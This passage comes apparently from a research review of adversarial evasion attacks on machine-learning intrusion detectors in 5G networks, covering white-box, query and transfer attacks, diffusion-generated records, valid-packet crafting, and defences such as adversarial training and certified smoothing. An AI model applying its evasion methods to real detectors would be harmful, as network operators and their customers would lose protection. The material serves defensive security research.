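Zaro's experiment also compares attackers with different levels of knowledge against the same detectors, which is unusual. The table gives the percentage of altered attack flows that each detector still flagged, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The moderate budget lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9, and the large one by about 5.

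| Detector | Budget | White-box (PGD) | Queries | Transfer (PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | Moderate | 97.0 | 90.9 | 99.7 |
| Convolutional network | Large | 22.0 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| Transformer | Moderate | 98.7 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| Transformer | Large | 82.4 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| Random forest | Moderate | Not applicable | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Random forest | Large | Not applicable | 99.8 | 100.0 |
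| XGBoost | Moderate | Not applicable | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| XGBoost | Large | Not applicable | 99.3 | 99.9 |

Transfer attacks were by far the weakest against the neural networks, with success rates well below the maximum of 100 per cent in the 2020 paper. The results do not conflict, because the 2020 rates count only records that had already fooled one model, and the models in that paper were less accurate and more alike. Together, the two sets of results show that a high transfer rate on NSL-KDD does not reliably predict transfer to other detectors.

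The query attack did more damage than the white-box attack, PGD, although the attacker knew less about the model. It tried a fixed step up or down in one feature at a time and kept any change that lowered the score, using at most 168 queries per flow. PGD took only ten steps, and more steps might have made it more effective. Zaro also ran the query attack on fewer flows than PGD, and the small attack families, on which the neural networks were weakest, made up a larger share of them.

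*Categorical Robustness Assessment* assumes that a model that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand weaker attackers. That holds only if the white-box attack finds the best possible change, and gradient methods often don't. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, an October 2026 study of small edge detectors, reports that attackers with black-box access evaded an XGBoost model 92.9 per cent of the time, while those with more information evaded it 61.9 per cent of the time, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

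The tree ensembles resisted the attacks far better than the neural networks. Zaro also ran an exact search on a sample of flows to check whether the attacks had missed any changes that would evade detection. The search proved that, for at least 99.8 per cent of these flows, no change permitted at the moderate budget could evade the random forest. Zaro suggests, without testing it, that the trees rely on the server's replies and the TCP flags, which the attacker could not alter. If so, the result depends heavily on the list of 42 features, and an attacker who could influence the replies might do better.

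These figures come from a random split, so the test flows had near-copies in the training data. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of each type of traffic and tested on the later part, the convolutional network's worst result at the moderate budget fell from 90.9 to 80.3 per cent.

Resistance to small changes is also a poor guide to how well a detector catches new attacks. Zaro retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out and then tested it on that family. The transformer had caught at least 94.6 per cent of altered flows at the moderate budget, but it caught on average 22.8 per cent of flows from the omitted families. The random forest caught 76.2 per cent and XGBoost 40.2 per cent, though the two had been equally hard to evade. An altered flood still resembles the floods in the training data, while a port scan may differ greatly from them.

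### Changing messages in a 5G core

*SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in signalling traffic. Its data contain five attacks that use PFCP, a control protocol inside the 5G core. A gradient step on a PFCP message could produce an invalid field or an impossible combination of flags. The network would then reject the message, and the attack would fail regardless of the detector's output.

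They therefore counted a change in features from x to x′ as feasible only if it met two conditions. First, some packet p′ must exist with F(p′) = x′, where F is the program that turns a packet into features. Second, p′ must comply with the protocol and do the same harm as the original packet. They chose by hand which fields an attacker could alter without breaking these conditions. A genetic algorithm then generated candidates, kept those with lower anomaly scores and recombined them, with at most 100 queries per packet.

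The attacker in this experiment does not know the detector's design, but can inject PFCP messages into the core, knows how the detector calculates its features and can see its score. These are strong capabilities for an attacker described as having little knowledge. Manca and colleagues report that the altered attacks substantially reduced detection. They tested no deep networks, so the result does not show how well an autoencoder, for example, would detect the altered attacks.

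Of the 1,085 attack packets in the test data, 1,026 belong to one flood and each of the other four attacks has between 12 and 22, so overall detection rates describe the flood almost exclusively. The best detectors before the evasion attack were ensembles with an F1 above 0.99, but their final stage was a classifier trained on the validation data. According to the paper's text, those data contain no attacks, but its table lists 1,085 attack packets, so the ensembles had probably learned from labelled examples of the same five attacks.

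### NetDiffuser

An operator might add a filter in front of the detector to remove records that look tampered with. FGSM and PGD tend to produce unusual combinations of values, which such a filter can recognise. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, March 2026) aims to produce altered records that look natural.

NetDiffuser uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to real traffic records in many small steps until no structure remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To create an altered record, NetDiffuser starts from a noisy one and removes the noise step by step. After each step, it slightly changes some of the features to mislead the detector, and the next step brings the record back towards normal-looking data. The features it changes are ones that correlate weakly with the rest, and they number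 between 16 and 30 depending on the dataset.

The experiments tested feed-forward and convolutional networks against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They used UNSW-NB15 and balanced samples of CIC-IDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. The filter in the table is MANDA, an existing method for spotting altered traffic records. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Data and detector | Attack | Before the attack | After the attack, no filter | After the attack, with filter |
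| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | FGSM | 89.1 | 16.4 | 62.2 |
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | NetDiffuser with FGSM | 89.1 | 65.7 | 46.8 |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | FGSM | 99.8 | 66.0 | 94.3 |
| CICDDoS2019, five hidden layers | NetDiffuser with FGSM | 99.8 | 97.4 | 64.4 |

Kumar and colleagues define the success rate as the relative fall in accuracy after filtering:

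success = (accuracy before − accuracy after filtering) / accuracy before

On UNSW-NB15, this gives 47 per cent for NetDiffuser and 30 per cent for plain FGSM. The headline claim of a success rate up to 29.93 per cent higher comes from the CICDDoS2019 results, where the rates are 35.51 and 5.58 per cent, so the difference is in percentage points.

In that case, though, NetDiffuser hardly fooled the detector, which was still 97.4 per cent accurate without the filter. With the filter on, accuracy fell to about 64 per cent. If the team measured accuracy only on the records that passed the filter, as their description implies, the filter must have discarded at least 93 per cent of all the records, because the 2.6 per cent that the detector got wrong could not otherwise make up 36 per cent of those left. If they counted discarded records as errors, the drop reflects the filter's mistakes. Either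 way, an operator could have avoided most of the damage by turning the filter off.

There is stronger evidence that NetDiffuser's records are hard to detect. On UNSW-NB15, the AUC of a second filter, Artifact, fell from 0.9985 against FGSM to 0.50 against NetDiffuser, which is no better than guessing. MANDA's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.76. A defence that looks for unnatural records could therefore give false reassurance.

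Accuracy also combines two errors the attack can cause: malicious traffic classified as harmless and harmless traffic classified as malicious. The paper does not report them separately, so its results do not show what share of malicious traffic went undetected.

The altered records may no longer be attacks. Kumar and colleagues describe adding noise until the original structure is gone. If nothing of the original flood remains, the model may rebuild a harmless flow, and the test would count an error when a detector correctly labels it harmless. The team compared the altered records with real ones statistically and inspected some by hand, but a record can resemble real traffic without doing what the original attack did.

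### Slices assigned by attack type

An average over all traffic can hide a weakness in one network slice. An experiment from August 2026 tried to measure this with TabNet, a neural network that selects which features to use for each record. The CICIoT2023 dataset has no slices, so the researchers assigned its attack records to slices by type of attack. Distributed floods went to the broadband slice; floods from a single source, traffic interception and DNS spoofing went to the low-delay slice; and botnet traffic, scans and injection attacks went to the slice for simple connected devices.

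On unaltered traffic, TabNet's F1 was 0.981, 0.956 and 0.483 on the three groups. Its overall F1 was 0.928 when weighted by the number of records, because the broadband group made up about 70 per cent of the data. With equal weight for each group, it falls to (0.981 + 0.956 + 0.483)/3 = 0.807. The gap reflects the model's poor recognition of rare attacks, several of which it never identified correctly, and is unrelated to evasion.

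The researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of TabNet, but they took the gradient from a substitute network and used TabNet's own feature selection to choose five features to change. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, under this attack and under plain FGSM, which changed all 46 features, on a sample of 8,000 records.

| Assigned slice | Unaltered | Five features changed | FGSM |
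| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband | 99.7 | 48.6 | 60.1 |
| Low delay | 93.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Simple devices | 78.4 | 77.1 | 35.5 |

For the low-delay group, accuracy after the attack was 0.023 times accuracy before it. The researchers infer that nearly all attacks on such a slice would go undetected, but the experiment does not support this because a misclassified attack can still raise an alarm. TabNet sorts traffic into 34 classes, and accuracy apparently counts any wrong class as an error, even when a flood from one source is labelled as the same flood from many sources. The share of attacks labelled harmless would show how many go undetected.

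Several of the changes may also not be possible in real traffic. Three of the five altered features record the use of TCP, UDP or the email protocol SMTP, and an attacker cannot easily make a small change to a UDP flood's use of UDP. The attack may also not have been very effective. Overall accuracy fell to 47 per cent at a budget of 0.1 but only to 61 per cent at 0.5. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough search would never do worse with it.

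Only TabNet failed almost completely on the low-delay group. Under FGSM, a random forest kept about 48 per cent of its original accuracy on that group and an ordinary feed-forward network about 51 per cent. Operators would still benefit from separate results for each slice, since a vehicle slice carries a small share of the traffic and detection there can fail without noticeably changing the average. To measure performance on each slice properly, researchers would need harmless and malicious traffic from every slice of a real network, because the same attack can reach any of them.

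## Evasion experiments with real traffic, and tests of defences

An attacker who wants to use an altered record must send packets that produce it and still do harm. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* found that a large proportion of records altered by standard algorithms were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks. Even when a record is valid, the attacker may be unable to reproduce it with real traffic.

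### The gap between records and packets

An attacker may find an altered flow record that would make a hijacked camera's flood look like ordinary video traffic, but the packets the attacker sends may not produce that record. For example, if the camera adds long pauses, the monitoring software may time out and split the flow into two records, neither of which matches the planned one. The server may also respond differently to the altered traffic, which changes every feature that depends on its replies. If the camera sends packets too slowly, the flood may do no harm.

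An attacker with many devices can slow each one to escape detection and still send as much traffic overall. If a camera has to slow from 600 packets per second to 60, ten cameras at the lower rate still send 600 in total. A detector that scores each flow separately would miss all ten, but one that also counts connection requests across the cell might detect the flood.

A complete test would send the altered traffic to a real target, record what reaches the detector, and measure the detection rate and the damage. Most published experiments do only some of these steps.

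*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, 2022) tested two attack detectors based on deep networks. The method trains a neural network to produce altered flows that respect the limits of real traffic. The detectors misclassified 99 per cent of these flows on average when the attacker knew the detector fully, and 85 and 70 per cent in two settings where the attacker knew less. These rates do not show how many of the flows would have worked as attacks.

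*Deep PackGen* (2023) trains a program by trial and error to alter packets so that they evade attack detectors without breaking communication. Preserving communication doesn't guarantee that the attack still works, since harmless packets also communicate. In *Adv-Bot*, Debicha concluded that botnet traffic could evade learned detectors even under practical constraints. *DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing learned detectors with simulated multi-stage attacks.

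*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) is the most detailed study of valid packets. It presents PANTS, a tool that lets operators test their own models. PANTS first finds an altered record that would fool the model. It then uses a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of rules, to look for a packet sequence close to that record. The rules describe the protocol, the attacker's abilities and how much the traffic can change without losing its purpose.

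In the main tests, an attacker in control of the sending device could delay a flow by up to 20 per cent of its duration, insert up to 20 packets and pad up to 20 per cent of the packets. A weaker attacker, on the route, could only delay packets. The median success rate across all the models and both attackers was 35 per cent. The stronger attacker succeeded far more often against models that identify which app a flow belongs to, with rates of 81 per cent against a feed-forward network, 94 per cent against a convolutional network and almost 100 per cent against a transformer.

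The models in this experiment recognise VPN traffic, identify apps and estimate the quality of video calls, but none detects attacks. A 20 per cent limit on delay is a reasonable way to keep a video call usable, but a flood attack would need a limit based on the damage it does. Jin and Apostolaki also never sent the sequences over a live network, so the experiment does not show how servers would respond. Still, an attacker can often find valid packets that fool a model, so protocol rules alone offer limited protection.

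*Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) describes a program that alters traffic live. It applies a fixed set of changes that works on any flow, so the sender does not have to store the traffic first. Small additions to the traffic greatly reduced the performance of several deep networks, but these were also general traffic classifiers.

### Attackers who control only their own phones

On a mobile network, an attacker normally cannot see the model's output or query it directly. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies a "myopic" attacker, who fully controls one or more phones but has no access to the operator's equipment. This attacker can guess some of the model's inputs, perhaps from published research, but does not know its design, training data or decisions.

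The experiments tested six functions that researchers have proposed for 5G, none of which is an attack detector. The last column gives the effect of the attack.

| Function of the model | Data | What the attacker's devices changed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate active use from background traffic, to assign slices | Recorded internet traffic | Number of packets and bytes | Large for three of six devices, small for the others |
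| Predict radio channel quality from other measurements | Synthetic 5G data | Reported signal strength, packets or bytes | Large for signal strength, none for packets or bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from past reports | Recordings from a 5G operator | One false report per minute | Errors accumulated over ten minutes |
| Recognise how a radio signal encodes data | Simulated signals | Noise in the signal | Accuracy fell, more for a deep network than for a random forest |
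| Divide transmission power among 20 phones | Simulation | Reported location | Other phones in the cell lost 3 to 20 per cent of their capacity |
| Choose a slice from the operator's own data | Public slicing dataset | Day and hour | None |

The evidence is stronger for some functions than for others. Random noise makes a radio signal harder for any receiver to interpret, so the fourth result is weak evidence of a weakness specific to machine learning. In the more surprising power experiment, the model's output was correct for the locations it received, but one location was false, so the attacker's phone got more capacity and its neighbours got less. Checking the reported locations would fix this, but training a better model would not.

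That experiment also suggests that an attacker may need little knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues compare it with earlier work in which an attacker controlled all 20 phones and could query the model. The earlier attack reduced capacity by up to 20 per cent, about as much as the worst-affected neighbour lost in the newer experiment, but it moved phones by only centimetres.

All six tests changed stored data. The team altered the raw recordings and then recalculated the features, which captures side effects that changing the features directly would miss. In the first test, adding packets and bytes also changed the duration of some flows and the number of bytes the server sent back, and moved some packets into other flow records. The attacker could not have set any of these directly.

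An attack detector at the edge could face the same problem if its inputs include measurements that phones report, such as signal strength. A hijacked phone can easily report false values. It would find it harder to hide how often it attaches to the network, because the base station counts attachments itself and a signalling storm needs many of them.

Open RAN could give an attacker more power than this study assumes. A malicious xApp runs on the operator's controller and, depending on its permissions, might be able to read a detector's output or change the detector's input. A detector that withstands false reports from phones could therefore still be vulnerable to an xApp on the same controller.

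### Training on altered traffic

Adversarial training trains a model on altered examples with their correct labels. The standard version replaces each training example with a copy altered by a gradient method. Jin and Apostolaki found that this made app-identification models harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary traffic. When they kept the ordinary examples and added the gradient-altered ones, the models stayed accurate but were no harder to fool. Adding valid packet sequences from PANTS worked much better, reducing the success of three attack methods by 50 to 58 per cent.

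The tests also included attackers who adapt to the defence. All three attack methods generated new attacks against the hardened models, and one of them, which learns by trial and error, was retrained against each model. Hardening also helped against attackers with greater abilities than those assumed in training. For example, against an attacker who could make twice as many changes and also split packets, the attack success rate on a feed-forward network was 72 per cent lower than before hardening. Some attacks still succeeded, and hardening does not guarantee protection against new ones.

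Hardening may reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic more than the study suggests. Jin and Apostolaki write that accuracy did not drop, but the lowest accuracy among their VPN models fell from 89.0 to 86.0 per cent after hardening, and the lowest for app identification fell from 76.7 to 74.0 per cent. On a network where nearly all traffic is harmless, a three-point loss of accuracy in an attack detector would mean about 30,000 more false alarms per million flows.

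In the 5G experiments, adversarial training protected the model that predicts channel quality from every attack tried, and reduced its accuracy when not under attack by only about 1 per cent. But Apruzzese and colleagues assumed that the operator had correctly predicted each attack. For the model that separates active from background traffic, they tried defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first. This slightly improved accuracy when there was no attack, but did not stop the attacks.

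### Features the sender cannot control

An operator can also remove the inputs that an attacker can change. For the channel-quality model, this stopped every attack and reduced accuracy by at most about 1 per cent. Knowing about this defence does not help an attacker, provided that the attacker cannot change the remaining inputs.

The slice-selection model was immune because most of its inputs were values set by the operator, such as the maximum packet delay allowed. Changing the day and hour had no effect. The model was also 100 per cent accurate before the attack, which suggests that the operator's values almost determine the right slice. An attack detector has a harder task because it has to judge the sender's behaviour, so it needs some inputs that the sender influences.

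The two kinds of input are also hard to separate. For example, Zaro's attacker could not change the server's replies, but in the 5G slicing experiment, extra packets from the attacker's phones changed them slightly. The safest inputs are probably those that an attacker can change only by weakening the attack, such as the number of connection requests in a flood.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training protects against the attacks that somebody thought to try. Certification instead aims to prove that no change below a certain size can alter a model's verdict. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The operator makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the most common verdict. If a share p of the noisy copies receives that verdict, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the verdict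 is safe from any change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the robustness radius. If σ is 0.2 and 97.7 per cent of the copies receive the same verdict, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 0.4. Since p comes from a sample, the method uses a cautious lower estimate, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

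Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which suits pixels better than a mixture of packet counts and times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, adjust the noise for each feature so that the noisy copies lie close to the boundary between verdicts. They tested the method on three detectors:

- **Kitsune** combines many small autoencoders and learns only from harmless traffic.
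- **CADE** looks for attacks unlike those in its training data.
- **ACID** sorts traffic into known classes.

The table compares average radii for ACID on traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| Traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FTP password guessing | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Distributed flood | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Botnet | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The radii for the attack classes matter most for evasion, and two of the three are much smaller than the radius for harmless traffic. For Kitsune, the published results cover only harmless traffic, so they show how much a harmless packet can change before it causes a false alarm, not how well an attack can hide. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, even if the detector has wrongly labelled an attack as harmless.

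Certification is also slow for an edge server. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each sample, and certifying 1,000 Kitsune samples took about 20 seconds on a 24-core server with a graphics processor. The average of 20 milliseconds per sample is twice the upper limit for the most urgent slices. Exact methods took between two and four hours for the same task.

Wang and colleagues also retrained CADE with the same noise as extra training data. The share of familiar traffic that CADE wrongly reported as new fell from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent, and CADE still detected all of the traffic from the new attack, infiltration. The detection result may mean little, because they used CADE's original settings. If those settings included the time of each flow, which Flood identified as a shortcut, the test was too easy to reveal any loss of detection.

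Smoothing can also work badly on a detector that was not trained on noisy data. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied it to detectors based on language models. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, only 14 to 33 per cent of verdicts were both correct and certified. Li's remedy adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can change, and adds it during training too.

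A more basic problem is that a radius in feature space does not correspond to a limit on changes to packets. Jin and Apostolaki point out that inserting one packet can move a flow well outside the certified region. For instance, if a flow's packets are one second apart, sending a dummy packet a millisecond after a real one cuts the shortest gap by a factor of 1,000.

Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *CertTA* (2025), address this by including padding, delays and inserted packets in the random changes. They tested six traffic models on two datasets against three kinds of attack, and obtained much stronger guarantees than earlier methods. Such a guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, as long as the changes stay within the certified limits. An operator would still have to check that those limits cover the changes a real attacker could realistically make.

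### Ensembles and filters

Combining several detectors seems likely to make evasion harder, since the attacker has to fool more than one. The benefit depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. In the PANTS experiments on app identification, usually more than half of the sequences that fooled one model also fooled another.

Suppose three detectors decide by majority vote, and a flow designed to fool one has an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling each of the others. The attacker needs to fool only one of the other two, which happens 75 per cent of the time. If any single detector can raise the alarm, the attacker must fool all three and succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. But if each detector has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, letting any one raise the alarm increases the combined rate to almost 3 per cent. An attacker who knows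 about the ensemble could also design the flow to fool all three at once.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of autoencoders in Kitsune's ensemble while keeping F1 at about 0.98. Their results suggest that adding members can make an ensemble less robust.

| Autoencoders | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average radius | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

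The radius was largest with two autoencoders and smallest with 32. Kitsune gives each autoencoder a different group of features, so they do not provide overlapping checks as the members of a voting ensemble would. The radius is also averaged over all features, so a high value can hide a single feature that is easy to exploit. Zaro's exact search, which targeted a whole random forest, remains the best evidence in favour of ensembles.

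Another defence is a filter, which runs before or alongside the detector and tries to recognise altered records. NetDiffuser weakened two such filters, MANDA and Artifact. MANDA compares the detector's classification with the structure of known harmless and malicious traffic and flags a mismatch. Artifact looks for records that have few others near them or that the detector classifies with low certainty.

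Wang and colleagues use the robustness radius as a filter for altered attacks, which tend to have a small radius because they often end up just across the boundary from the attack class. In a test with botnet flows altered to look harmless to ACID, the filter caught all of them with a precision of 94.6 per cent. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and harmless flows, about 5.8 per cent of the harmless ones triggered a warning. At that rate, if only one flow in 10,000 were altered, fewer than one warning in 500 would be correct.

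The attack in this test aimed only to change ACID's classification. An attacker who knew about the filter could make larger changes to move the flow further from the boundary, although this might make the attack less effective. NetDiffuser's success against Artifact shows the danger of relying on tests that don't include such an attacker.

### Easier ways in

Sceptics argue that real attackers have little reason to use these evasion methods. Obtaining a detector's parameters would probably require breaking into the operator's systems, and an intruder with that access could do worse things than disguise a flood attack. Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that real attackers weigh the resources an attack needs against its benefits and do not care about making the smallest possible change, and they designed their myopic attacker accordingly.

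Zaro's results support the sceptics in another way. The transformer was much worse at detecting new families of attack than moderately altered versions of known attacks. An attacker trying to evade it would therefore do better to choose an unfamiliar attack than to disguise a familiar one, and would need no knowledge of machine learning.

Jin and Apostolaki reply that an operator should not depend on keeping a model secret, and that attacks already work without access to the model's parameters, although less often. In their tests, the trial-and-error method had a median success rate of about 20 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for PANTS. They regard successful evasions as a sign that a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. If so, hardening the model might also help it handle ordinary changes in traffic, but their accuracy tests used random splits and could not show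 this.

The 5G experiments address the argument about cost more directly, because the attacker needs only a phone and a rough idea of the model's inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed several telecoms companies, which agreed that such attacks were feasible. Their agreement is a good reason to test a model against these attacks before installing it, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried them out.

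## Evidence from operating mobile networks

Few researchers have tested a learned detector on real customer traffic from an operator, and those who have mostly looked for faults and crowds rather than attacks. In their 2026 review, Hussain and colleagues write that labelled attacks in real call records are almost impossible to obtain outside operators' research departments. Privacy law requires anonymisation, which destroys the links between data sources that a detector needs to learn. Operators also have commercial reasons to keep the load on each cell secret.

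### Call records from Milan and Trentino

The main public source is a set of call records that Telecom Italia released for a research competition in 2014. *A multi-source dataset of urban life in the city of Milan* (Barlacchi, De Nadai and colleagues, 2015) describes how the company prepared it. The records cover Milan and the province of Trentino from 1 November 2013 to 1 January 2014. For every ten minutes they give five numbers: texts received, texts sent, calls received, calls made and internet activity. Telecom Italia divided the true counts by a secret constant.

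The company also converted the records from base stations to squares on a map. The number of records in square i at time t is

S_i(t) = Σ_v R_v(t) × A_{v∩i} / A_v

where R_v is the number of records in coverage area v, A_v is the size of that area and A_{v∩i} is the part of it inside the square. If a coverage area spans four squares equally and has 80 calls, each square receives 20. Later papers often call the squares "cells", but neighbouring squares can share a base station. Milan has 10,000 squares, each 235 metres wide, according to *Quantifying the differences in call detail records*. The figure of 1,000 given by Barlacchi and colleagues is apparently a misprint.

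The records come from real customers but have no attack labels. If an attack took place during those two months, a detector trained on the records would learn it as normal traffic.

### A detector with 98.8 per cent accuracy

*Mobile Edge Computing-Based Data-Driven Deep Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports an accuracy of 98.8 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.44 per cent. An earlier version, in *Deep Learning-Based Big Data-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Cellular Networks* (2019), reached an accuracy of 94.6 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent. The full method appears in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Anomaly Detection for the Efficient Management and Security* (2021), the doctoral thesis of Hussain, who is also the 2026 review's first author.

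The detector, a feed-forward network with 16 hidden layers, looks for outages and congestion in the Milan records. Its inputs are the five numbers for one square in one ten-minute slot. Hussain trained a separate network for each square on 781 slots, tested it on another 335, and averaged the results over 1,000 squares.

Because the data had no labels, Hussain created them with a rule. Let μ be the average of the five numbers in the training data and σ their standard deviations. A slot x counts as anomalous if

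‖x‖ < ‖μ − σ‖ or ‖x‖ > ‖μ + σ‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The network therefore learned to imitate a formula that uses the same five inputs. Applying the formula directly would give 100 per cent accuracy and no false alarms on this test, so the result is not evidence that the task needs deep learning.

A false-positive rate of 0.44 per cent would also produce many false alarms across a city. Milan's 10,000 squares, with 144 slots each per day, require 1.44 million classifications a day. If nearly all the slots were normal, about 6,300 of these would be false alarms. An edge server responsible for 100 squares would get 63 a day, or one every 23 minutes. If one slot in 10,000 contained an attack and the detector caught 97 per cent of the attacks, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

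The detector would raise far more alarms in total under Hussain's own labels. The reported accuracy, recall and false-positive rate are consistent with one another only if about a third of the test slots counted as anomalous. The rule should produce roughly that share, since 32 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation from the average. At that rate, the detector would raise about 46 alarms per square per day, and the test would count almost all of them as correct, although an operator would probably regard most of them as ordinary variation.

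### Adding artificial attacks

Hussain changed some of the Milan records to imitate the effects of attacks, and assumed in the calculations that an attacker controls 6 per cent of the phones in a square.

| Attack | What the phones do | Change to the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent calls | Start calls but stop before the other phone rings | Outgoing calls divided by 33 |
| Signalling attack | Open and close data connections repeatedly | Internet activity multiplied by 43 |
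| Text-message flood | Send texts in bulk | Sent texts multiplied by 170 |

Hussain estimated that the 863 phones in a square normally send 103 texts in ten minutes. During the text-message flood, 52 hijacked phones would send 17,368 and the rest would send 97, for a total about 170 times the normal one. The estimate of 863 phones is too high because it uses the square's width, 0.235 kilometres, as its area in square kilometres. The correct area gives about 200 phones, but this hardly affects the multipliers, which depend mainly on the share of hijacked phones.

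Hussain arranged 81 neighbouring squares as a small image and trained two convolutional networks to mark those under attack. A six-layer network was more than 91 per cent accurate in every square for each attack. A 50-layer network did better when all three attacks occurred together, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. About a quarter of the test labels were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 75 per cent accurate.

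These tests show that a network can recognise large changes against a background of real customer activity. They do not show that attacks would cause those changes, and some of the assumptions are doubtful:

- Hussain represents silent calls as a sharp fall in call records, on the assumption that legitimate users can no longer get through. The 2026 review cites the same research but describes the sign of this attack as a high frequency of very short calls.
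- The signalling estimate counts six records each time a phone opens and closes a connection. Barlacchi and colleagues describe one record at the start and one at the end. Using two records would reduce the increase from 43-fold to about 15-fold.
- A real flood adds messages, whereas Hussain multiplied the existing number. This makes the artificial attack weaker where normal activity is low, which may be one reason why the networks did well in busy parts of the city.
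- Hussain chose the attacked squares at random. In reality, an attack on one base station would affect all the squares it serves.

A simple threshold would be a useful baseline for the neural networks. A rule that flags any square with 20 times its usual number of texts might catch most of the artificial floods.

### Checking alarms against football matches

Researchers can also compare a detector's alarms with a calendar of known events. Hussain's plots for a square near Milan's San Siro stadium show surges in activity on 1 and 22 December 2013, when football matches took place. According to the 2026 review, Franco-Valiente and colleagues used match schedules and exhibition calendars to check a detector on the same records.

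An alarm during a match shows that the detector responds to a real change in behaviour, but not that it can detect attacks. A security team would consider it a false alarm. Alarms at other times are hard to judge because they may be mistakes or responses to events missing from the calendar.

*Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) tests whether a detector of network faults avoids false alarms during a match at a stadium with more than 80,000 seats. The detector predicts each cell's load from the behaviour of its neighbours. It raised no alarm in the 204 cells around the stadium, although traffic rose sharply and the area was not in its training data. This suggests a way to reduce the false alarms that crowds cause, but the test covered only one event. The method may also miss attacks that raise traffic across a whole district, since they could look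 like a crowd.

### Private records from operators

Hussain and colleagues compared 28 detectors and listed three as tested on private operator data. One of the three comes from *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Mobile Edge Computing-Based Anomaly Detection in Cellular Networks* (2020), which reports up to 96 per cent accuracy. A chapter of Hussain's thesis appears to describe the same study, but it uses the public Trentino records. If so, only two of the listed detectors were tested on private operator data.

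The other two are 2024 studies by Aziz and Bestak, who analysed a year of an operator's call records with clustering and other methods that do not use deep networks. The table compares the studies' scores, as listed in the review, with those of the 98.8 per cent detector.

| Method | Records | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network | Public Milan data | 98.8% | 0.98 |
| K-means clustering | 14 million private records | 96.7% | 0.60 |
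| Density-based clustering and isolation forest | 37 million private records | 98.1% | 0.76 |

The accuracies are similar, but the F1 scores are much lower on the private records, probably because anomalies were rarer there. If e is the share of wrong verdicts, the share of verdicts that are correct alarms is

TP = F1 × e / (2(1 − F1))

For k-means, 3.3 per cent of all verdicts were wrong, so correct alarms made up about 2.5 per cent, fewer than the mistakes. A program that never raised an alarm would have been between 94.2 and 97.5 per cent accurate.

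The review's accuracy range of 91 to 98 per cent for call-record detectors is therefore weak evidence of how well they catch attacks on a working network. Six of the eight call-record studies with an accuracy figure in its table have Hussain as first author, and they appear to use the public Italian data with artificial labels or attacks.

### Detectors on live networks

The clearest example of a learned detector helping an operator involves faults. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) applied a neural network to unlabelled performance counters from a large mobile network. The model gave high anomaly scores to about 30 sites in one area, which pointed to widespread instability. It also revealed that new core equipment was cutting off calls too early because of a wrong setting. In a third case, it detected a problem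 affecting roaming customers before any of them complained. After engineers changed the settings, both the counter and the anomaly score returned to normal.

These cases show that a detector can find useful things in live data without labels. They don't show how many other alarms wasted the engineers' time, or whether the detector would recognise an attacker, who may try to keep the counters looking normal.

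A detector that runs on phones provides more direct evidence about attacks. *Guardians of the Air*, by Wu, Al Ishtiaq and colleagues, presents 5GShield, which looks for fake base stations and tampering with control messages. An operator may not notice a fake base station, because the phone connects to it directly. 5GShield compares a base station's announced settings with those of its neighbours and uses a graph neural network to examine the messages that follow.

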